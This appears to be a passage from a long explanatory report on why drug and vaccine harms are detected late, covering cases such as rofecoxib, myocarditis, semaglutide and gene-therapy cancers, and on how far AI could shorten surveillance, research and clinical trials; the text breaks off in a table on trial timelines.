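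Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, took longer to identify. The FDA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines in December 2020. The first reports of an unusually high number of cases came from Israel, Spain and the United States in February and March 2021 (Buoninfante, Andeweg and colleagues, *Myocarditis associated with COVID-19 vaccination*, 2024). The CDC's advisory committee reviewed the evidence on 23 June, by which time Americans had received about 296 million doses.

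Latency doesn't explain the difference. *Use of mRNA COVID-19 Vaccine After Reports of Myocarditis Among Vaccine Recipients* (Gargano, Wallace et al., 2021) reports that symptoms began a median of two days after vaccination in the cases CDC doctors confirmed in people under 30. But myocarditis also has other causes, and the extra cases came mostly in young men after a second dose, which was given three or four weeks after the first. There were about four reports per million doses across all ages and doses, compared with 63 per million second doses among boys aged 12 to 17. Analysts who looked only at the overall rate could easily have missed the problem, and no one could see it until enough young men had received two doses.

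### Waiting for someone to suspect the drug

Regulators have traditionally relied on voluntary reports of side effects. A doctor or patient has to suspect the drug and then file a report. Analysts look for drugs with an unusually large share of reports mentioning a particular reaction. If 5% of the reports about a drug mention liver failure, compared with 1% of the reports about other drugs, the proportional reporting ratio is five. A common rule is to investigate when this ratio exceeds two, there are at least three cases, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

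Hashiguchi, Imai and colleagues (2015) examined what slows this process down in *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions*. They tracked six drug reactions in FDA's database, recalculating such measures every three months after launch. Three of the reactions were on the label from the start. The other three were identified later: severe liver injury from the antibiotic telithromycin, suicidal behaviour with the anti-smoking drug varenicline, and pancreatitis with the diabetes drug exenatide.

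For reactions already on the label, the median time from the start of the illness to the report was 99 to 126 days, depending on the drug, and a safety signal emerged two to ten months after launch. For the three unlisted reactions, the median reporting time was 173 to 328 days, and a signal took 18 to 44 months to emerge. After FDA issued public warnings about those three, the median reporting time fell to between 16 and 87 days. Doctors evidently reported a reaction much faster once they knew to look for it.

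Hashiguchi and colleagues then recalculated the dates as though every late report had arrived 15 days after the reaction began.

| Reaction | Actual time from launch to signal | With reports after 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Liver injury, telithromycin | 18–23 months | 9–11 months |
| Suicidal behaviour, varenicline | 19–24 months | 7–12 months |
| Pancreatitis, exenatide | 33–44 months | 0–5 months |

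These estimated savings are probably too high, especially for exenatide. Its statistical signal emerged only in 2008, after FDA's first warning in October 2007, and some of the reports behind it may exist only because the warning prompted people to look back at past cases. If so, faster reporting would not have produced them two years earlier. The researchers also chose the six reactions by hand and left out slow-developing ones such as cancer.

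Voluntary reporting can work badly when a drug's side effect is a common illness, as it did with rofecoxib. Arthritis patients are often old, and people rarely suspect a painkiller when an old person has a heart attack. Patadia and colleagues searched the World Health Organization's international database and found that the first report naming rofecoxib as the suspected cause of an acute heart attack arrived in late 2003, more than four years after the drug's approval. The statistical signal appeared in the last quarter of 2004, when the drug was already off the market. Of the 2,422 reports eventually filed, 93% concerned heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal but were reported only after the publicity.

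### What health records could have shown about rofecoxib

Hospitals record a heart attack whether or not anyone blames a drug. Linking those records to prescriptions removes the need for a doctor to suspect the drug first. Several teams have used old records to estimate how much sooner this would have revealed rofecoxib's heart attack risk.

Patadia and colleagues found that data from the European network up to the third quarter of 2000 showed 4.5 times as many heart attacks during rofecoxib use as without it, four years before the signal appeared in the voluntary reports. They caution that their method did not correct for differences between users and non-users, and that getting access to the data might have taken another six to twelve months. The ratio later settled at around two, close to the 1.9 that a placebo-controlled trial found for a broader set of cardiovascular events. The early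 estimate was therefore probably too high, perhaps because the first patients to receive the drug were sicker than average.

British records give a somewhat later date. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods on patients who had taken the drug between 1999 and 2004. The first, a case-control study, compared current rofecoxib use in 3,218 patients who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with that in 10,745 similar patients who did not. It would have detected the risk after the drug had been on the market for three years. The second, a case-crossover study, compared each patient's rofecoxib use in the three months before the event with their use in earlier periods. It would have detected the risk after two years.

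The case-crossover method cancels out patient traits that don't change, such as sex or genes. But when a drug is becoming more popular, people are more likely to be taking it in a later period than in an earlier one, which makes even a harmless drug look risky. That may have inflated the two-year result of a nearly fourfold risk, since the ratio over the whole period was only 1.83. Moslemzadeh and colleagues also cite a Danish study that detected the link after a year and a half with a method designed to correct for such trends, compared with three and a half years with an ordinary cohort comparison.

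The excess risk in the British data was clear only among people who had taken rofecoxib continuously for more than three months. So even if a million people had started taking the drug on the first day, a week of data would not have revealed the risk.

All these researchers knew which drug and which illness to examine, but a monitoring system in 1999 would have had to pick that pair out of thousands.

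### Watching many drugs at once

The FDA created its Sentinel System in 2008 to search insurance claims and health records for drug harms. By 2016 it held data on 178 million people, according to Patadia and colleagues. If 1% of them started a new drug, and analysts compared them with an equal number of non-users, the 20,500 person-years in the example above would accumulate in about two days. *Conducting Prospective Sequential Surveillance in Real‐World Dynamic Distributed Databases* describes using such data to measure risks too rare for trials and to test repeatedly for harm as new records arrive.

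If analysts test for harm every month at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone will eventually trigger alarms for many harmless drugs. Sequential tests require stronger evidence at each check, so that the chance of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period stays at 5%.

*Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) describes an early trial of this approach, which replayed old data from nine American health plans with about eight million members. The trial detected four of five known drug harms, 13 to 39 months after monitoring began, and raised no alarm about two drug-illness pairs chosen because they had no known link.

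Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger replay in South Korea, reported in *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*. They linked vaccination records for more than 43 million people to national insurance claims and ran the test month by month, using only the claims that would have arrived by each date. They found signals for anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) on 30 April 2021 and for myocarditis on 30 September, and none for heart attacks or for a bowel condition that served as a control. Both signals came before Korean regulators acted, but the myocarditis signal came three months after the American committee had reviewed the same problem. Reports from countries that vaccinated young people earlier therefore revealed the problem sooner than a near-complete national database did.

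Jeong and colleagues tested only four conditions, but an automated system that checked 1,000 harmless drugs against 100 illnesses each, at the 5% level, would raise about 5,000 false alarms. Cutting the expected number to one would require a significance level of 0.001%, and detecting a 1.5-fold risk of heart attack would then take about 790 events instead of 256. With a million people, the wait would be three weeks instead of one, so large databases can use strict thresholds against chance findings without adding much delay.

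They have no such protection against errors in the data. Staff at the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a CDC monitoring system, tested their methods by comparing two whooping cough vaccines. The older vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures, the opposite of what earlier studies had suggested. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* traces the result to strong trends in recorded seizure rates, which most likely arose because the participating sites had become better at collecting data. More records of the same kind would have made the wrong result look more certain without correcting it.

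### Semaglutide: enough patients, conflicting answers

The same difficulty affects the current question of whether semaglutide, sold as Ozempic for diabetes and Wegovy for obesity, raises the risk of NAION (non-arteritic anterior ischaemic optic neuropathy). In NAION, the optic nerve loses its blood supply and the patient suddenly loses vision in one eye. FDA approved semaglutide for type 2 diabetes in 2017. The European Medicines Agency's safety committee concluded in June 2025 that NAION was a very rare side effect of the drug.

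The first cohort study, by Hathaway and colleagues, came from a specialist eye clinic in Boston. *Semaglutide and the Retina* reports that among patients with diabetes, 17 of 194 on semaglutide developed NAION, compared with 6 of 516 on other drugs. After matching similar patients, the researchers estimated that those on semaglutide had 4.3 times the risk (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 11.3). The three-year incidence on semaglutide was 8.9%, but this is a poor guide to the risk for ordinary users because doctors had sent all these patients to the clinic with suspected eye or nerve problems. In a broader group of semaglutide users, according to *The science of safety*, the incidence was 14.5 per 100,000 person-years.

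Larger studies followed quickly, and they disagree.

- *Semaglutide and Nonarteritic Anterior Ischemic Optic Neuropathy* drew on 37.1 million adults with diabetes in 14 databases and found a small increase in risk.
- Among US veterans, *New-Onset Nonarteritic Anterior Ischemic Optic Neuropathy and Initiators of Semaglutide* found roughly double the risk: 0.29% on semaglutide and 0.13% on another type of diabetes drug, over a median of 2.1 years.
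- A study of the US military health system found a much *lower* risk on semaglutide, with an odds ratio of 0.36, as *Beyond efficacy* reports. A Danish and Norwegian study found a 2.8-fold increase.

A shortage of data can't explain a spread this wide. Suppose NAION affects 10 in 100,000 people each year and semaglutide doubles that rate. Detecting the increase would take 88 cases, which would occur over about 590,000 person-years, half of them on the drug. The 15 million American adults now taking semaglutide accumulate that half in about a week.

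A likelier explanation is confounding, which occurs when the people who take a drug already differ in risk from the comparison group. Diabetes and high blood pressure both make NAION more likely, and doctors may give semaglutide to patients whose disease is worse. If its users already had a 30% higher risk, and the records didn't show why, the rate ratio would be about 1.3 even if the drug were harmless. A bigger study would give the same 1.3 with a narrower confidence interval. The rate ratio also depends on which drug the researchers choose for comparison.

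Randomisation would remove the confounding, but a trial of 590,000 person-years is hardly practical for one rare side effect. Most of the evidence points to a small increase in risk, and regulators can warn patients without knowing its exact size. Several larger studies followed the first report within about two years, so analysis is no longer especially slow, but a fair comparison is still missing.

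### Where AI could help

AI could save time in the middle of the chain. It could read doctors' notes for injuries that nobody reported, sort duplicate reports, and check whether a patient's records meet the definition of a disease. CDC doctors reviewed 484 patient records for myocarditis, and 323 had met the definition by the time Gargano and colleagues published. A language model could plausibly make a first pass through such records in minutes. AI could also run a dozen study designs where a team now runs one or two, and check whether the result holds in all of them.

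The 2026 replays from Korea and Britain used conventional statistics, so the time savings they found came from having linked records and testing them early. AI might contribute most by making such testing routine for every drug, but it can't make up for missing or late records. *Machine learning-assisted mRNA vaccine pharmacovigilance*, a 2026 review, attributes the difficulty of spotting risks early partly to long delays and under-reporting in voluntary systems. If hospital data take six months to reach the analysts, faster analysis won't shorten that wait.

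Confounding limits AI for a similar reason. Sentinel Initiative's *Sequential Surveillance for Drug Safety in a Regulatory Environment* lists what makes drugs harder to monitor than vaccines: people take them for long and varying periods, doctors start prescribing them for new conditions, and many other factors affect who gets them. A model might find clues in free text that insurance claims lack, such as how ill a patient looked, but it can't adjust for differences that nobody recorded.

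More searching also raises more alarms, and even a justified alarm can make people less willing to take a vaccine. MacNeil and colleagues report that willingness to take the Janssen vaccine fell from 49% before the pause in its use to 19% a few days into the pause.

### How long do regulators take once the evidence exists?

The FDA approved rofecoxib (Vioxx) based on trials that lasted three to six months in patients at low risk, according to *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it*. The drug went on sale in May 1999. In June 2000 the FDA received the results of VIGOR, a large trial in which 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on naproxen, an older painkiller. The American label gained a warning in April 2002, and Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. Rofecoxib was on the market for 64 months, including 51 after the FDA received the VIGOR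 results.

Scientific uncertainty accounted for part of those 51 months. VIGOR compared rofecoxib with naproxen rather than a placebo, and one interpretation was that naproxen protected the heart, making rofecoxib look worse than it was. The question remained open until a placebo-controlled trial, APPROVe, showed a higher risk with rofecoxib after 18 months of treatment. The trial had to run long enough for that risk to appear, but a company or regulator determined to settle the question could have started one sooner.

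Existing data might also have helped. The European records compared rofecoxib with no rofecoxib, so a protective effect of naproxen could not easily explain the excess they showed in 2000. Mount Sinai's *Trial Data Conclude That Cardiovascular Risks Associated with Vioxx* describes a pooled analysis of Merck's trials that showed a 35% higher risk of cardiovascular events or death by June 2001. Three more years of data raised that estimate only to 43% by September 2004.

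The delay harmed patients. David Graham, an FDA drug-safety scientist, told the US Senate that rofecoxib had probably caused 88,000 to 139,000 additional heart attacks and similar events in the United States, and that 30 to 40% of these patients had probably died (Graham, 2004, *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH*).

Rofecoxib was not unusual in this respect. Across the 462 withdrawn medicines that Onakpoya and colleagues studied, the median gap between the first published report of harm and the first withdrawal was six years. For 71% of them, the best evidence before withdrawal was still case reports, which are also what typically raises the first suspicion. In those cases, waiting for a large study that then settled the question can't explain the delay, although further case reports may have strengthened the suspicion. When the first report came early, withdrawal did not follow any faster.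 Faster detection alone might therefore just lengthen the time a drug stays on sale after its harm is known.

The pause in Janssen COVID-19 vaccinations shows how short this last step can be. CDC's vaccine advisers were already meeting every week, other vaccines were available, and a pause was easy to reverse. The advisers held two emergency meetings and voted 10 to 4 on 23 April, ten days after the pause began, to resume vaccination with a warning about clots.

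## Which harms appear late however closely people are watched?

Even a regulator that acted within a day would have to wait for harms that take years to develop. The gene therapy elivaldogene autotemcel (Skysona) is an unusually clear example. It treats boys with cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy, an inherited disease that damages the brain. Doctors collect a boy's blood stem cells, use a modified virus to insert a working copy of the faulty gene, and return the cells to his body. When FDA approved the treatment in September 2022, three of the 67 patients in its trials (4%) had developed a blood cancer. By July 2025, ten of the same 67 patients (15%) had developed one, according to FDA (2025).

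Duncan, Bledsoe and colleagues (2024), in *Hematologic Cancer after Gene Therapy for Cerebral Adrenoleukodystrophy*, report that the first seven cases appeared 14, 26, 28, 36, 42, 57 and 92 months after treatment. Only one appeared within two years. If doctors had instead treated 67,000 boys and followed each for two years, with the same pattern they would have seen about 1,000 cancers and could have estimated the two-year risk very precisely, at 1.5%. They would have known that the treatment was dangerous, but not that the risk would grow at least tenfold.

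### Why more people can't replace more years

Counting in person-time works only if the risk is the same in every year of use. If a harm begins in the tenth year, a million people followed for one year supply a million person-years and no information about it. For a harm of this kind:

*detection time = latency + counting time*

The counting time is how long enough cases take to build up once the harm has begun. Suppose a drug has no effect on the heart for five years and then doubles a 1% yearly risk of heart attack. By the formula used earlier for heart attacks, analysts need about 88 events, which take about 5,900 person-years of follow-up to occur, counted from the start of the sixth year.

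| People who start the drug on the same day | Latency | Counting time | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 years | 5.9 years | 10.9 years |
| 10,000 | 5 years | 7 months | 5 years 7 months |
| 1 million | 5 years | 2 days | 5 years 2 days |

Increasing the number of people from 1,000 to 10,000 saves more than five years. An increase from 10,000 to a million saves only seven months, and any further increase would save at most two days.

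In practice people start a drug at different times, and including newer users can make a late harm harder to detect. If only 5% of current users have taken the drug for five years and their risk doubles, the rate among all users rises by just 5%. Detecting an increase that small takes about 17,600 events, compared with 88 for a doubling. Analysts can avoid the problem by comparing long-term users separately, if the records show when each person started.

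Latency also varies from person to person, as the Skysona cases show. A larger population includes more of the people in whom the harm develops fastest, so the first case can appear sooner, but not before the shortest biologically possible latency has passed.

### How long cancers take to appear

A tumour usually needs several genetic changes in the same line of cells, and they happen largely at random. Suppose a treatment causes the first of five changes, and each of the other four occurs at a low, constant rate. The chance that all four have happened then grows roughly with the fourth power of time. Of the cancers that would appear within ten years, a five-year study would detect one in 16, and a one-year study one in 10,000. Real tumours are less regular, partly because one mutation can make the next more likely, but the calculation shows how a treatment can seem safe for years before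 it causes many cases.

The World Trade Center Health Program, run by the US government, treats people who fell ill after exposure to dust and toxins from the attacks of 11 September 2001. It covers a cancer only if a minimum time passed between the first exposure and the diagnosis, so it has had to decide how short that time can plausibly be. *Minimum Latency & Types or Categories of Cancer* (Howard, 2012) sets out the limits, which the programme last revised in 2015.

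| Type of cancer | Minimum latency | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen) | 11 years | Cases observed after exposure to asbestos |
| Other solid cancers | 4 years | Low estimates from models of radiation risk |
| Thyroid cancer | 2.5 years | Low estimates from models of radiation risk |
| Childhood cancers | 1 year | A National Academy of Sciences report |
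| Cancers of the blood and lymph system | 0.4 years (146 days) | Low estimates from models of radiation risk |

These figures are deliberately low. Evidence on minimum latencies is scarce, and where statistical estimates differ, the programme uses the shortest to favour patients. Typical latencies are much longer. In a review of 1,105 mesotheliomas that Howard cites, the median was 32 years, and a third of the diagnoses came at least 40 years after the first exposure. The shortest latency on record for liver cancer caused by vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, is 12 years. Pancreatic tumours take nearly 18 years to become evident after the first mutation.

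Howard found little research on whether a very high dose makes cancer appear sooner, but the existing human studies suggest that heavier exposure gives more people cancer without shortening the wait. Giving a few volunteers or animals a high dose could still help, because researchers would need less time to count enough cases.

### Diethylstilbestrol: cancer in the next generation

From the 1940s, American doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to pregnant women, hoping to prevent miscarriages. *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina* (Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer, 1971) described eight patients aged 15 to 22 with a vaginal cancer that doctors had hardly ever seen in women so young. Seven of their mothers had taken DES during the pregnancy, while none of the 32 mothers in a comparison group had. Later that year, the FDA advised against using the drug in pregnancy.

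Almost all of this delay was latency. Eight cases were enough to make the link because the disease was so rare at that age, much as six unusual clots were enough to pause the Janssen vaccine. But even a perfect register of exposed children would have shown nothing in 1950, when the oldest were still at primary school. Few of the cancers appear before puberty, which suggests that DES altered the tissue before birth and that later hormonal changes helped to turn it cancerous. If so, the delay depended on how quickly girls mature.

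Fewer people could have been exposed during that wait, even if the wait itself could not be shortened. A large controlled trial in Chicago had found by 1953 that DES did not prevent miscarriages. Doctors who acted on that result could have spared nearly two decades of pregnancies from exposure without knowing anything about cancer.

### Leukaemia after gene therapy

Gene therapies can cause cancer in a way that researchers can trace in the tumour. Many of these therapies add a gene to a cell permanently by using a vector, usually a modified virus, that inserts its DNA into the patient's own. Nobody controls exactly where the inserted DNA lands. If it lands beside a gene that promotes growth, it can switch that gene on.

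This happened in early trials for SCID-X1, an inherited disorder that leaves infants with almost no immune system. Five of 20 patients later developed leukaemia, and in four of them the vector had activated the same cancer gene, *LMO2*, according to *Delivering genes with human immunodeficiency virus-derived vehicles*. Four of the leukaemias appeared 31 to 68 months after treatment (Hacein-Bey-Abina et al., 2008), and the fifth appeared at 24 months (Howe et al., 2008). All five children had benefited from the therapy, so a trial that ended after a year would have looked like a success.

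Researchers then redesigned the vectors to make them less likely to activate neighbouring genes. Skysona uses one of these newer designs, but some patients still developed cancer. In the six patients for whom Duncan and colleagues had the data, the dominant cancer cells carried vector insertions in or near known cancer genes. Six of the seven patients with cancer had also acquired mutations that the vector did not cause directly. The need for these additional mutations helps to explain why one boy fell ill after 14 months and another after nearly eight years.

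Cancers that appear years after gene therapy are not always caused by the vector. *Curing Sickle Cell Disease by Allogeneic Hematopoietic Stem Cell (HSC) Transplantation* describes two patients in a sickle cell trial who developed leukaemia three and five and a half years after treatment. Investigators did not find that vector insertion had driven either case. *Fertility-preserving myeloablative conditioning using single-dose CD117 antibody-drug conjugate* suggests that sickle cell disease itself may produce pre-cancerous cells, and that the chemotherapy given before patients receive the new cells could then favour these pre-cancerous cells or damage them further. Researchers have to wait to see whether a cancer occurs, but AI could plausibly speed up the laboratory analysis needed to work out its cause.

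### Why FDA advises up to 15 years of follow-up

FDA's *Long Term Follow-Up After Administration of Human Gene Therapy Products* (2020) recommends different periods for different products:

- 15 years for vectors that insert themselves into the patient's DNA, such as those used for SCID-X1 and Skysona.
- Up to 15 years for genome editing, and for viruses or bacteria that can lie dormant or cause lasting infections.
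- Up to five years for adeno-associated virus (AAV) vectors, whose DNA mostly stays separate from the patient's chromosomes.

The follow-up periods depend on how long the product can keep having effects. An inserted gene lasts as long as the cell that carries it and that cell's descendants. Genome editing permanently changes DNA and may also alter it at unintended sites. A dormant virus can reactivate. FDA also had evidence of leukaemias from earlier trials. Under the guidance, patients have a physical examination every year for the first five years. After that, investigators should contact them at least once a year, which they can do by telephone or questionnaire.

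The 15-year figure dates from 2006 guidance, which drew on three advisory committee meetings in 2000 and 2001 and on laboratory and clinical experience. It is a judgement about a reasonable period more than a measurement of when the risk ends. Five years of follow-up would have missed the Skysona cancers diagnosed at 92 months and at ten years, and 15 years would have caught both. But no one has followed enough patients long enough to know how many cases come after year 15, and FDA advises lifelong monitoring for Skysona.

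New evidence also calls into question the five-year figure for AAV. On 6 November 2026, FDA (2026) announced that it was investigating cancers in children who had received Zolgensma, an AAV therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that can be fatal. Gardner (2026) reports in *Novartis reveals cancer cases possibly linked to gene therapy Zolgensma* that Novartis, the manufacturer, had counted nine patients with tumours. In two of them, laboratory analysis found vector DNA in or just ahead of a cancer gene called *GLI1*, according to Newsroom America's *FDA Investigating Serious Risk of Malignancy Linked to Zolgensma Gene Therapy* (2026). FDA is evaluating whether the long-term follow-up studies are adequate. It still considers the therapy's benefits greater than its risks.

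The FDA had approved Zolgensma in May 2019, nearly seven and a half years earlier. That interval is a feedback delay, but it is weak evidence about latency because doctors treated children throughout the period. Cathomen (2026), in *Novartis meldet Tumorfälle nach Gentherapie Zolgensma*, points out that in 2001 researchers described tumours in mice after AAV gene therapy, and Zolgensma's label already mentioned a theoretical risk. Researchers could not determine the size of the risk in children from the mice, and nine reports among more than 6,000 patients are not yet enough to do so. Some of the tumours may have other causes, the laboratory work is incomplete, and some children have had much less time than others to fall ill.

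### Damage that builds up with use

Bisphosphonates, such as alendronate, protect people with osteoporosis by slowing the removal of old bone. This removal also clears away microscopic cracks, so in a few people who take the drugs for years, cracks may accumulate until the thigh bone breaks straight across after little or no injury. FDA approved alendronate for osteoporosis in 1995. Odvina and colleagues (2005) described nine patients with unusual fractures after three to eight years on the drug, and FDA added a warning about thigh fractures to bisphosphonate labels in 2010.

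*Atypical Femur Fracture Risk versus Fragility Fracture Prevention with Bisphosphonates* (Black, Geiger and colleagues, 2020) reports on about 196,000 women in California, 277 of whom had an atypical femur fracture. Compared with women who had taken a bisphosphonate for less than three months, those who had taken one for three to five years had about nine times the risk, and those who had taken one for eight years or more had about 44 times. The multiples are uncertain because so few women had a fracture early on, but the risk clearly rises with longer use.

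The risk from bisphosphonates climbs gradually, so a very large database might pick up a small increase after two or three years, well before it becomes serious, but no database could have measured the eight-year risk before 2003. Late discovery also does less damage with bisphosphonates than with a gene therapy, because patients can stop taking the drug, and Black and colleagues found that the risk then falls quickly. For most users, the benefit was far larger than the harm. Over three years of treatment, the drugs prevented an estimated 149 hip fractures for every 10,000 white women and caused two of the unusual fractures.

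### Harms that show only as a child grows

Some injuries occur before birth but can't be detected until the child is old enough that the affected ability should have appeared. Valproate, an epilepsy drug, can impair a baby's brain development if the mother takes it during pregnancy. Meador, Baker and colleagues (2013) tested the children of women who had taken one of four epilepsy drugs while pregnant. At age six, those exposed to valproate had an average IQ of 97, compared with 105 to 108 for the other three drugs. A newborn can't take an IQ test, and tests of very young children predict later ability poorly.

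Doctors had prescribed valproate since the late 1960s, though, so waiting for the children to grow up accounts for only a small part of the delay. Most of the delay occurred because nobody had set up a study that followed them. Even when a harm takes years to appear, most of the delay in detecting it can be avoidable.

### How many drug harms are of this kind?

No study appears to measure what share of known drug harms have a long latency. The cohorts described earlier don't separate latency from the time people took to notice a harm, but they allow a rough upper limit. If a harm always takes more than five years to appear, nobody can report it in the drug's first five years on the market, unless it appears in people who took the drug in earlier trials. Onakpoya and colleagues found that for 31% of the withdrawn products launched after 1960, the first report came five years or more after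 launch. In Doernberg's cohort, FDA acted on 130 drugs, and for 39 of them (30%) its first action came after year five. So harms that take more than five years to appear probably account for less than a third of the cases in either group.

The true share is likely to be well below that, since many late discoveries concern harms that appear quickly. For example, researchers linked phenylpropanolamine to strokes after 62 years, but the strokes had come within days of a dose. Bennett and colleagues list a report, made 13 years after the anaemia drug epoetin was approved, of deaths and tumour growth among breast cancer patients who took it. That finding came from a single clinical trial, which an independent safety committee stopped early, so the deaths had not taken 13 years to develop. An earlier trial could have revealed them.

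Other gaps in the data, by contrast, could lead to an undercount of late harms. The drugs in Doernberg's study had a median follow-up of 12.1 years, too short to reveal a cancer like the one DES caused. A drug with an early warning for one harm may also have a second, later one, which a count of first actions misses. Most of the drugs in these cohorts are conventional medicines that leave the body within days or weeks. The share with late harms could be higher among treatments that permanently change a patient's DNA.

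### What a clean early record proves

Suppose a new drug has been on sale for a few years and no late harm has appeared. How reassuring that is depends on how many late harms would have shown themselves by then. Let *p* be the chance, before anyone takes the drug, that it has a serious late harm, and let *F* be the share of such harms that would have appeared by the present date. Then:

*chance that a late harm remains = p(1 − F) ÷ (1 − pF)*

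For example, if *p* is 10%, 100 out of 1,000 drugs have a late harm. If *F* is 5%, five of those harms are known so far. Of the 995 drugs with clean records, 95 will still cause harm, so a clean record lowers the chance of a late harm only from 10% to about 9.5%.

| Share of late harms that would have appeared (*F*) | Chance that a drug with a clean record still has one |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 5% | 9.5% |
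| 25% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

The 10% is illustrative but plausible. In Doernberg's cohort, 39 of the 560 drugs (7%) drew a first action after year five. That share would rise with longer follow-up, though many of those actions probably concerned harms that had appeared earlier but gone unnoticed.

The formula doesn't include the number of patients, but that number matters indirectly. The formula assumes that people notice a harm as soon as it appears, which isn't true of a drug with few users or poor records. If doctors notice only half of the harms that have appeared, an *F* of 50% is equivalent to 25%, and the remaining chance is 7.7% instead of 5.3%. Better surveillance can help doctors notice the harms they are missing, but it can't raise the share of harms that have appeared.

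*F* is also hardest to estimate for new kinds of treatment, where it matters most. For a drug of a familiar type, researchers can look at when earlier drugs of that type caused harm. For a new kind of treatment, they have to use a figure from something that may behave differently, as the FDA did when it set a shorter follow-up period for AAV therapies than for those using other vectors.

A period without illness can be stronger evidence of safety if doctors also check for changes that come before illness. Most cancers leave biological traces long before anyone feels ill, and after gene therapy, laboratories can see from the first day where the vector has inserted itself. For Skysona, knowing the insertion sites has so far been of limited use. According to FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2025), every patient in the trials has insertions in *MECOM*, the gene involved in most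 of the cancers, and nobody knows which of those insertions will lead to disease. A single family of cells that makes up a growing share of the blood is a more informative sign, especially once it passes 10%. Doctors look for it twice in the first year and annually after that, and they check blood counts at least every three months.

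## Can AI shorten medical research and clinical trials?

AI could shorten medical research and clinical trials, because much of the decade between a drug's first human dose and its approval is spent on recruitment, paperwork and gaps between trials. How much time AI can save overall depends on how much of the rest is waiting that cannot be shortened.

### How much faster could laboratory research go?

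Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, reviewed reports of research done with language models, AI agents and robotic laboratories. They divided a biomedical project into nine tasks. Eight are mainly cognitive, from reading the literature to publishing the paper, and the ninth, carrying out the experiment, is physical. They collected 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications, including these:

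| Task | Usual time | Time with AI or robots | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a set of 20 chemical compounds | 120 hours | 72 hours | 1.7 times |
| Analysing measurements of single cells | 10–20 minutes | 5 minutes | 2–4 times |
| Running 688 chemistry experiments | Half a day each | 8 days in total | About 40 times |
| Finding genes whose activity differs between samples | 10–12 hours | 5 minutes | 120–140 times |
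| Writing an encyclopaedia-style science article | 10–40 hours | 8 minutes | 75–300 times |

Most of the reported speed-ups were either below three times or very high. Hebenstreit and colleagues used the low group as a guide and assumed that AI could already make a whole project twice as fast. For much more advanced AI, they assumed speed-ups of 100 times for cognitive tasks and 25 times for physical ones.

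The large reported speedups come from single tasks under favourable conditions, and some were reported by the systems' own developers. One commercial laboratory claimed to produce publishable data 90 times faster, but by its own figures the time to publication only halved, from about two years to one. Robots also gain much of their speed by handling many samples at once, which doesn't shorten individual experiments.

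Hebenstreit and colleagues then applied their assumptions to a hypothetical three-year project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of physical work. The physical work includes three months of fixed waiting for biological processes, such as cells growing. The table shows the project's new length in months.

| | Physical work at today's speed | 2 times faster | 25 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
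| **Cognitive work at today's speed** | 36 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| **2 times faster** | 24 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| **100 times faster** | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

In the fastest case, the project takes 3.6 months, a tenfold speed-up, and three of those months are the fixed wait. Infinitely fast thinking and infinitely fast robots would raise the speed-up only to 12, so it hardly matters whether 100 and 25 are the right numbers. The result depends far more on the assumed three-month wait. If nine of the 12 physical months were fixed, the same AI would make the project less than four times faster.

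Eight senior biomedical researchers judged these estimates against projects they had led, which took six years on average. Seven of the eight thought the highest speed-ups were too optimistic for carrying out experiments, and seven thought so for generating hypotheses. All seven who answered thought the same about designing experiments. They found large speed-ups more believable for ethics approval and writing papers. All eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to limit progress at least moderately.

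Eight people are too few to represent the field. Their doubts about hypotheses are also forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and biologists have no special authority on that. Their remarks about waiting deserve more weight because they are describing their own projects. One pointed out that drawing blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time, and another that the study had to measure an effect three months after treatment.

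Much of the time counted as cognitive work in such projects is also spent waiting. Ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average, and one study found that peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers worked for only about six hours in each round. An AI reviewer could save those six hours, but journals would have to reorganise how they work to eliminate the rest of the delay.

Blekhman is more pessimistic in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* because if reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, doing them 100 times faster saves less than 5%. Hebenstreit and colleagues count two-thirds of their example project as cognitive work, partly because they include approvals and publication. Blekhman considers those institutional delays that AI barely shortens, along with the 12 to 18 months it takes to win a grant.

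Such delays can still be shortened. Blekhman describes a start-up, Capable, that announced a laboratory able to go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. It reached this speed by building its own animal facility, getting its protocols approved in advance and keeping vets on standby. Only one of the six parts of its platform designs drugs.

### Where do the years in a drug programme go?

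Clinical development took a median of ten years in 2025, according to *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) by IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies. For 2011 to 2020, *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports 2.3 years for phase 1, 3.6 for phase 2, 3.3 for phase 3 and 1.3 for regulatory review.

Some delays in each phase are biological, because drugs and diseases take time to act. Others are statistical, because researchers need enough patients, or enough heart attacks or fractures, to tell a real effect from chance. The rest are administrative. In the table below, the start-up time comes from CenterWatch's *Phase 3 trials significantly rising in complexity, says CSDD*, the recruitment time from Applied Clinical Trials (2026), and the gap between phases from Applied Clinical Trials' *Characterizing White Space in the Quest to Drive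 Development Speed* (2021). The times for closing the data and for review come from CenterWatch's *Trend of Longer Trial Timelines is Likely to Continue*.

| Part of the programme | Measured duration | Kind of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 3 start-up, from final protocol to first patient visit | 211 days (2016–2021) | Administrative |
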